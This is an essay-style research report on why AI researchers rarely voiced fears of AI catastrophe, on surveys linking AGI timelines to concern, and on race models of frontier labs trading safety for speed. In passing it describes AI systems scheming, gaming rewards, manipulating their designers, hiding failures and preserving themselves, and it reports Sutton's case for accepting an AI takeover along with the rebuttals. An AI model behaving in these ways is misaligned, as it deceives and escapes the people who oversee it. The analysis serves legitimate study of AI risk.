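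That result suggests that concern was more common than it appeared from public discussion, although "on balance bad" covers much milder outcomes than extinction. Etzioni's article had also quoted an unnamed AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologized for this, but a younger researcher reading the original would have seen that agreeing with Bostrom could bring ridicule.

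### Why people who changed their minds told nobody

In 2022, three people who followed the issue closely argued in public about why the warnings had not spread further. Someone had accused the groups building human-level AI of going ahead despite knowing the risks, and Michael Page replied that most of the people involved did not know them. He thought nobody had laid out the case very clearly, and that anyone claiming a technology would kill everybody should face a high burden of proof. Asked whether OpenAI staff widely discussed the danger, which had figured in the company's founding, he indicated that they did not.

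Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with safety researchers, thought it was very hard to convince people that their jobs do harm, however good the argument, because their salaries depend on not understanding it.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with both. He pointed to dozens of introductions to the subject, written for every kind of reader. He thought salaries were a small part of the explanation, because researchers could say far more about the danger without coming close to having to resign, and many could easily find other work. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers who became convinced of the danger did not tell their peers. They feared sounding weird, expected colleagues to hear an attack on the field, and had no professional custom to follow, since scientists rarely forecast a technology and then hold back work because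 of it.

If Bensinger is right, silence can sustain itself even when many people are worried. A researcher finds the argument troubling but says nothing, and a colleague who sees no alarm concludes that there is no reason for it. Krueger, in *Facing ai extinction* (2023), says he reasoned this way before he joined the field. He knew the arguments, but "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years among them, he concluded that the main reasons they weren't worried were cultural and historical.

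Bensinger also described how AI researchers want their work to sound important, which means playing up what AI will do, but also want to sound serious, which means playing it down. He listed several ways to reconcile these aims, such as arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" is the right term, placing the big effects in an indefinite "someday", or promising in general terms that AI will help to cure cancer. Someone who talks like this can be very optimistic about AI in public without describing it in enough detail for anyone to ask what could go wrong.

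He also observed that people often treated even an argument that human-level AI was a century away as irresponsible speculation. Such a norm discourages researchers from arguing that the danger is remote as much as from voicing concern, because both require discussing the danger publicly.

Page's account has some support. One person who had read most of the introductions on Bensinger's list replied that many were old, long or too informal to evaluate. Krueger also found that AI researchers were often ignorant of the arguments. But unclear arguments don't explain Krueger's conversations at conferences, because people who hear that their work might kill everyone, and don't see why, would normally ask.

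An engineer who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab gave an account closer to Bensinger's. The engineer said that raising the subject, even over lunch, was a faux pas because colleagues found it distracting and rude, and associated it with a crowd they disliked. Another correspondent, also from a large company, offered a more innocent explanation: people who struggle every day to make a model do anything useful find it hard to imagine one improving itself.

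Habryka's theory is harder to judge from this exchange, since a salary can affect what people believe as well as what they say. Of the three accounts, only Bensinger's directly explains the polite silence, but it rests on the impressions of someone who had spent years trying to be heard.

### What counts as a result, and whose harm it is

Embarrassment is one barrier to talking about danger, and the field's rules about what counts as a finding are another. Machine learning researchers expect an experiment, a benchmark score or a proof. Krueger points out in a 2023 article that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would actually kill everyone. A careful argument that it might is therefore not a result in the usual sense, and conference reviewers have no standard way to grade it.

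Safety researchers responded by building their own institutions, which made the separation worse. Transformer reports that many of them publish on their own forums and skip the conferences, where even a fast review takes about three months. When Krueger asked why, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. As a result, a researcher who reads only conference papers would rarely see their arguments. This may help explain why so many experts in Field's survey did not know what instrumental convergence meant.

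Disciplines also differ in which harms they notice. In a 2007 study, Maria Powell (not the historian of the Lake Como meeting) interviewed scientists at a large American research university about nanotechnology, including some who were developing new materials and others who might later study the health effects. Most of the developers thought the materials posed no new or substantial risk, while most of the health-effects group worried that they might. The developers also considered a narrower range of uncertainties and were less likely to think the concerns had a valid scientific basis. Powell attributed the difference to the groups' training, the information they came across and how much they dealt with other disciplines.

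Her study was small and exploratory, and it can't separate the effect of developers' training from that of their stake in their materials. A larger survey of nanotechnology specialists separates these better. It found that their role in the technology made no difference to how they saw it, but their discipline did. Physicists and chemists thought mostly of opportunities, while toxicologists and social scientists also thought of risks. Other research has found that scientists in industry play down technological risk compared with those in universities, so the employer probably matters too. AI has no obvious equivalent of the toxicologist, a specialist in harm whose standing developers already accept.

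Machine learning researchers did come to take responsibility for some harms. In 2022 Percy Liang of Stanford organized an open letter condemning Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on a notoriously racist message board and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there without revealing that a machine wrote them. Prominent researchers signed within a day. The engineer who described the lunchtime faux pas cited this episode to argue that most practitioners learn their moral responsibilities from their community, and that their community had accepted that it was responsible for addressing fairness and hateful speech but not loss of control.

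Researchers on these accepted harms generally call their field AI ethics, and Krueger traces its rift with AI safety to about 2016. Some people began to argue that talk of superintelligence distracted from damage AI was already doing, such as discrimination. Krueger calls this zero-sum thinking, but attention and funding are limited, so the complaint had some basis. It also gave researchers a moral reason to avoid the subject, in addition to the social one. At the engineer's lab, colleagues suspected that anyone who raised the larger danger cared more about it than about underprivileged people who were already suffering.

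A later version of the complaint is that companies promote fears of extinction to advertise their products. Krueger answers that AI safety is older than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The companies therefore did not invent the worry, but they could still exploit it, and Transformer accuses them of doing so. A critic who thinks AI is mostly hype doesn't expect transformative AI, and so isn't neglecting its risks. The criticism is less useful to a researcher who does expect it.

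### Was the field right to distrust speculation?

In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni wrote that scientists must assess claims about AI risk "based on data". AI researchers had good reason to think so, because confident speculation had embarrassed their field twice and a community that reasons without evidence can convince itself of almost anything. The worry still applies to safety research. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper warning that studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, may repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on language in apes, when a close-knit group of scientists read too much into their animals' behavior.

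But a rule against claims without data applies to reassuring claims as well. Nobody had data showing that superintelligent machines would be safe, or that they were too far off to foresee. Dafoe and Russell compared the critics to people who would stop nuclear engineers from analyzing meltdowns because cheap electricity is useful. Bensinger argued that a grave risk should lower the amount of evidence people need before they investigate it, but not the amount they need before they believe in it. Researchers could reasonably remain unconvinced by Bostrom, but they had a weaker case for treating the inquiry itself as disreputable, especially since the field's own panel had recommended research on verifying how complex systems behave.

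Once researchers had capable language models, they could test some of the claims about danger. Krueger thinks these models did more than any argument to convince his colleagues that the problems safety researchers had described were real. Skeptics and believers could now argue about how to interpret experiments, a kind of argument machine learning researchers know how to have. By 2025 Saphra was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to one training program for safety researchers had risen about twentyfold in three years. Researchers no longer have to begin with speculation, but some of it remains because tests on existing models still can't show how a much more capable successor would behave.

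## Do researchers who expect powerful AI soon worry less about it?

Researchers who expect powerful AI soon probably don't worry less about it. In most of the relevant surveys and interviews, researchers who expect powerful AI worry slightly more about catastrophe than colleagues who doubt it is coming. They also tend to be keener on building it quickly, which may be why they look unconcerned to outsiders. The evidence is thin because the headline results of most surveys, like those of Michie's in 1972, give forecasts and fears separately, without showing whether the same people hold both.

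### What researchers have told surveyors

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a survey from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

The best-known surveys are those Katja Grace has led for the research group AI Impacts, which emails researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They drew 352 replies in 2016 and 738 in 2022, response rates of 21% and 17% according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better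 and more cheaply than people, 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents had estimated. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but a year later AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

Four other teams have since gathered opinions in different ways. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers to name their greatest worry in their own words. Field, whose survey showed how few experts knew the safety literature, asked them whether they agreed with nine statements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed staff at frontier labs as well as academics. The Forecasting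 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel that answers new questions every month. Several of these teams asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work.

| Source | When | Who answered | Response rate | Expectation | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues | About 15% | 50% chance of machines better at every task by 2047 | Median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
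| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 7.6% began; 4.3% gave usable answers | 51% think AGI inevitable (no date asked) | 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Field | Published early 2025 | 111 experts, two-thirds of them academics | About 10% | 42% think AGI too far away to be worth worrying about | 43% think catastrophic risks overstated |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier-lab staff | 14% | Lab staff mostly see a clear path to automated AI research | 20 of 25 call that automation one of the most severe and urgent risks |
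| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Standing panel of experts | Not comparable | Median date for AGI 2050 | 57.5% expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years |

The figures for concern vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name the disinformation she sees every day when asked for one worry. The 5% median comes from a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the same question. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers.

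Field's most quotable result also needs careful interpretation. He found that 78% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Evidently a person can think that researchers should be concerned without being very concerned themselves.

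### Expecting AGI, wanting it and fearing it

Field comes closest to testing the link between timelines and concern. The more strongly people agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.33, which means one answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. This suggests that people who think AGI is near are a little more worried, but the first statement is a poor measure of timelines because it combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry. Someone who is unworried for other reasons might agree with it anyway.

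The paper's results on "timelines" are easy to misread because Field asked respondents when people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it to be built. Of those who answered, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually and 7% never. People who wanted it soon agreed more strongly that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, against 1.8 for people who never wanted it built. Wanting AGI soon therefore goes with less concern, while expecting it soon seems to go with slightly more.

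O'Donovan and colleagues found both tendencies in a much larger sample. Only 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, though this was more than the 1% among those who didn't. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that they saw more benefits than risks overall. The two results may describe different people, since the 5% who worry most about losing control may be the ones who want to slow down. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable also may not expect it soon.

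In the interviews, the researchers who expected most from AI were again more worried. Those at frontier labs mostly thought that AI would improve steadily until it could automate AI research, and all of them said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed what might follow. The participants who expressed little concern were largely academics, who also saw more technical obstacles. One PhD student thought that most AI researchers never considered the problem. The overall pattern is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's complaint about the pioneers, but the sample was only 25 people, and 157 others declined to be interviewed.

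A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, gives another reason to doubt that enthusiasm about AI stops researchers from worrying about it. In the survey, 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 21% had a simply positive view. Among the general public, 21% saw both high risks and high benefits.

The main evidence pointing the other way comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the groups that expected more from AI were also more positive about it. Members of the public expected AI to have a smaller impact by 2040 than the experts did, yet only 42% of them thought its effect on the United States would be positive, against 57.5% of experts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts (2047 against 2050), and 70% of them thought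 the effect would be positive. But the groups also differ in many other ways, and someone can expect a positive effect overall while fearing a small chance of disaster. Two-thirds of Grace's respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July, is the clearest case of lab staff combining short timelines with concern. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that progress. Because this wasn't a survey, nobody knows how many of their colleagues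 read the statement and disagreed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. If that result holds up, concern has spread well beyond safety specialists, though a person might favor slowing down without expecting AGI soon.

On this evidence, it is more likely than not that researchers who expect powerful AI sooner worry somewhat more about it. A single large survey that collected both a timeline and a risk estimate from each respondent could overturn this conclusion.

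### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Field found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research such as instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the concept well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is too gloomy, since others had heard the name or knew a little.)

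Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but the correlations are weak, none stronger than about 0.3, and they can't establish whether unfamiliarity leads to skepticism or skepticism leads to unfamiliarity. People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and presumably chose that work because they were worried. A few such people can produce a fair part of a weak correlation.

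The survey included a small experiment that could separate cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: a summary of the danger by Stuart Russell, a dramatic scenario of fast AI progress, an older warning about technology in general, or an ordinary news article about AI. When he asked for their opinions again, concern had risen a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers are unworried only because nobody has explained the argument to them. The evidence is weak because only 87 people reached this part of the survey and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

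How people conceive of AI may influence their concern about it more than familiarity or timelines do. Field's respondents fell into two groups. One saw future AI as a tool without goals that people could switch off, and thought others exaggerated its dangers. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, drew a similar distinction between tool and mind from 57 interviews with AI professionals. If this is what divides researchers, two of them could both expect AGI in 2029 but disagree about whether to fear it.

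Researchers' beliefs may affect where they work, which complicates the comparison between labs and universities. Participants in the 2025 interviews said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier labs. Working at a lab might convince people that progress is fast, as one former employee claimed, or labs might hire people who already thought so. Worried academics also have a reason to keep quiet. One student said that bringing up an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

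Then there is the question of who replies. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a version of the same extinction question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their average before the event was about 50%, roughly three times the researchers' mean, presumably in large part because worried people go to such events. The same thing can happen more quietly in an email survey. Suppose that 10% of researchers are seriously worried and that they are three times as likely to reply as everybody else. They will then make up 25% of the replies:

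(0.10 × 3) ÷ (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.25

The error could also run in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most groups they could check. That makes bias from factors like seniority less of a concern, but it can't show what the people who didn't respond think.

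Who chooses to answer a survey can distort both the measured levels of timelines and concern and the relationship between them. If some people answer because they expect AGI soon and others because they are worried about it, the sample will include too few people who neither expect it soon nor worry about it. The correlation between expecting AGI soon and worrying about it will then be lower among respondents than in the field.

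Finally, many of the forecasts aren't firm beliefs. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds for every *occupation* until 2116, though the two are close to being the same event. Alexander suggests that many respondents had spent their careers on problems like computer vision and might never have considered the question in those terms. He also notes that respondents in 2022 expected several milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT reached them in about three months. Answers this sensitive to wording can't correlate very strongly with anything, so the true link between timelines and concern could be stronger than these surveys suggest.

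### Researchers who expect rapid progress and aren't alarmed

Researchers can also be unconcerned because they have thought about the risks and concluded that they are low. Yann LeCun is the obvious example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01%. But he has long argued that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, so people who think very capable machines are coming and are still calm about it are more relevant here.

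Some researchers who expect powerful AI soon think people can fix problems as they appear. Participant 6 in the 2025 interviews, a research scientist at a frontier company, objected to the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody one day gets self-improvement working. This participant thought self-improvement was already happening, gradually and in plain view. Another lab researcher, Participant 4, worried that limits set in advance would look "pretty silly" afterward and might block harmless progress. On this view, engineers can make AI safer by learning from failures, as they did with other technologies, and rules written before the failures are mostly guesses.

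Grace's respondents gave the gradual view some support. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of first surpassing them, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If they are right, there would probably be time to react. Participant 6 also said it would matter if people discovered they could no longer understand how a model works at all, which shows that the participant had considered the risk.

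The main reply is that repair works only if people notice the failure, survive it and have time to correct it before the next one. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design their successors. Without such frameworks, it is hard to be confident that the process will stay gradual enough for people to repair failures, though their absence doesn't show that the outcomes will be bad. The case for fixing things later is strong for faulty code or invented facts, where failures are frequent and visible, and weakest for a system that has learned to hide its failures.

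A different argument, from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, is that models learn human values along with human language. The essay argues that these values appear throughout the text language models learn from, and that they can't be very complicated, since children pick them up in a few years. Developers can also inspect and adjust a neural network directly, which nobody can do to a human brain. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. If their argument is right, it holds however soon powerful AI arrives.

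Modern language models weaken one of the oldest worries about AI, but others remain. Wiener's bottle factory was dangerous because the machine had no information about what its owner really wanted, whereas a language model could easily explain why nobody wants a warehouse full of unsold bottles. But a model can understand a value without acting on it, just as con artists understand trust and abuse it. Developers also then train models by rewarding success at tasks, which can teach them to pursue the reward by whatever means work, as in McCarthy's example of the machine that controls its designer to get its button pressed. And human writing contains plenty of cruelty and ambition, so even a faithful copy of human values might not be safe with a great deal of power.

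Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the method of training by reward), urged his audience in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* to prepare for AI to take over from humanity and not to resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that this is inevitable because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can stop the research. He said researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He thinks people could regard such machines as their offspring and take pride in them. Sutton expects machines to surpass us, but he doubts that language models will lead to AGI, so he isn't predicting it in two or three years.

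Most people who disagree with him would say he has argued for the wrong thing, because even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it is good or that every possible successor would be equally good. A successor might feel nothing, or care about nothing that people would recognize as worthwhile, so it matters a great deal how and when the change happens. Even people who would be happy to have a successor could object to being forced out by it. Billions of people alive now would also have to live through the change, without having been asked whether they want it.

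Sutton's position shows a weakness in using survey questions about probability to measure worry. Someone who agreed with him might think humanity is very likely to lose control permanently and not be worried at all, while another researcher might put the chance at 2% and lose sleep over it. Their answers would wrongly suggest that the first researcher is more worried.

### What the heads of the labs expect

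The people who run frontier labs give some of the shortest forecasts. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a similarly short forecast for "minimal AGI", his term for an AI that can do the mental work an ordinary person typically can. His 65% estimate for its arrival before 2028 was provisional, but he put the chance above 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

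These dates are about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which is much more demanding than Legg's. It requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Lab leaders may also know things that outsiders don't, though skeptics among the 2025 interviewees pointed out that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate. Past accuracy doesn't show which dates are more likely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later.

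These leaders haven't dismissed the danger in public. Hassabis, Legg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10–25%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Neither a belief that AGI is far away nor ignorance of its possible dangers explains why these leaders keep building it.

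## How do competition and careers reward speed over care?

The heads of frontier labs expect AGI soon, have said publicly that it could be catastrophic, and go on building it. One possible reason is that the first lab to build it would keep much of the profit, while nearly all the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people with no stake in the company. Economists call harm that a decision does to outsiders an externality. Someone who disregards an externality isn't necessarily ignorant or confused, and may have judged the consequences for themselves accurately.

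### Two labs in a race

Suppose two equally able labs are racing to build transformative AI, and each can be careful or hurry. The winner collects a prize worth 100, but only if there is no disaster. In a disaster, each lab loses 200, whichever of them caused it, and society loses 10,000. The chance of disaster is 2% if a careful lab wins and 6% if a hurried one does. Each lab wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a lab that hurries alone wins 80% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration.

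If both labs are careful, each can expect:

0.5 × 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 45

If only one hurries, the overall chance of disaster is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2%, or 5.2%. The hurried lab can then expect:

0.8 × 0.94 × 100 − 0.052 × 200 = 64.8

The same method gives the other payoffs.

| Payoff to a lab that is | If its rival is careful | If its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45 | 9.2 |
| Hurried | 64.8 | 35 |

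Each lab does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 35 each, though they would get 45 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Society's expected loss triples, from 200 to 600. Even if speed were less decisive than the example assumes, a lab with a careful rival would still do better by hurrying as long as doing so gave it more than about a 57% chance of winning.

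The obvious remedy is to make labs lose more in a disaster. If each stood to lose more than about 819, a lab would do best to be careful when its rival was careful. Above 3,425, it would do best to be careful whatever its rival did. Between those figures, a lab does best to match its rival, so both could be careful if each trusted the other. A lab that bore society's whole loss of 10,000 would always be careful. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If it goes bankrupt at 500, the threat of a larger penalty won't deter it any further, whatever the liability law.

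Both thresholds grow in proportion to the prize. If the labs come to think that winning is worth 1,000, the thresholds rise to about 8,190 and 34,250. This is how capability optimism can sharpen a race. Optimists should also expect a disaster to be worse, but most of the additional harm would fall on other people, and bankruptcy still limits what the company can lose. (Extinction would cost the founders their lives, which bankruptcy does nothing to limit, but they have the same lives to lose whether the prize is 100 or 1,000.)

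So far, the labs in the example have taken risks knowingly rather than neglected them. But the example also shows why a lab might not try to find out how large the risk is. With the original prize and a hurried rival, hurrying is the better choice until the chance of disaster after a hurried win exceeds about 35%. The lab would hurry whether that chance was 6% or 30%, so it has little commercial reason to pay for research to find out which figure is right.

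At 30%, each lab expects to lose 25 by racing. If it dropped out while its rival kept racing, it would expect to lose 60, with no chance of the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same thing in a fuller model. Once there are enough firms in the market, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this is why some firms call for regulation. If a rule binds everyone, no firm has to race to keep up.

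### More teams, more enmity and more information

Many later models of AI races build on or respond to the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

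Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one where nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But with *n* teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

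*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

(If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety.) Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with μ, because cutting corners helps a team relatively little when skill varies widely.

The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they produce the model's most surprising result. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2:

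| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race to build AI becomes more dangerous when teams know more about skill levels, because they can better judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. If everyone's skill is public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second team, so it takes almost none when it is barely ahead.

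Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows its own skill but not the others', only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins a race with many teams. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

### When rivals might hold back

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once, the team with the best score always wins, and nobody can watch a rival and respond. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are nearly level and cut corners, or that they are far apart and relax. The second effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees a win, so races are usually safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. Their historical example is the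 atomic bomb. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Letting rivals respond to each other makes a larger difference. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader holds back out of self-interest, without a regulator. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, much as in the two-lab example when the loss from a disaster is between 819 and 3,425. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

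Distrust can also keep firms racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) considered two firms that would each stop if the other did, but suspect that the other may never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. They quote Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would favor a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Such remarks don't commit anyone to anything, but they describe firms that want to stop together and can't rely on each other, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

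Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of labs competing for a prize from the effect of their not fully counting the danger they create for others. He modeled the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research, chosen to maximize the labs' joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance would be 12%. If the contest remained but each lab fully counted the danger its own research added, the chance would be 33%.

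Rivalry seems to matter more than the externality here, but this is partly due to Gan's assumptions. He took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the rivalry so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. A less obvious result is that the labs respond to extra safety work by going faster. Making each of them spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only to about 54%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

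These models differ on whether one lab can slow the others by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that rivals also slow down if the first lab's commitment is credible. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back slightly, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they already have.

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, but raised their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would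 matter, but neither prediction held. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and after their opponent had chosen it.

The researchers found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so someone should test it again. Still, players in the experiment took the risk even though it fell only on themselves. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between countries, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about those who are behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind isn't very capable, that country doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

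### What researchers gain from speed

The race between labs affects which work earns individual researchers credit and money. A researcher can cite a higher benchmark score at a promotion review, but usually can't prove that an accident would have happened without their work.

Publishing used to favor capability work heavily, but this has changed. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that safety's share of papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of all 55,794 papers accepted in that period. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a different definition and ten conferences, and found that the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Most of the recent safety authors had no identified link to the specialist safety organizations or their funders, so ordinary researchers evidently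 think the subject is worth a paper. However, these counts only show what conferences accept, and hiring committees may value other things.

It is harder to tell what companies reward. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 papers on safety and reliability among 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI, or 20%, compared with 14% for academic papers. The higher corporate share may not mean that companies care more about safety than universities do, because frontier labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. Readers made this objection to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which found safety's share of Anthropic's publications falling. They also pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research.

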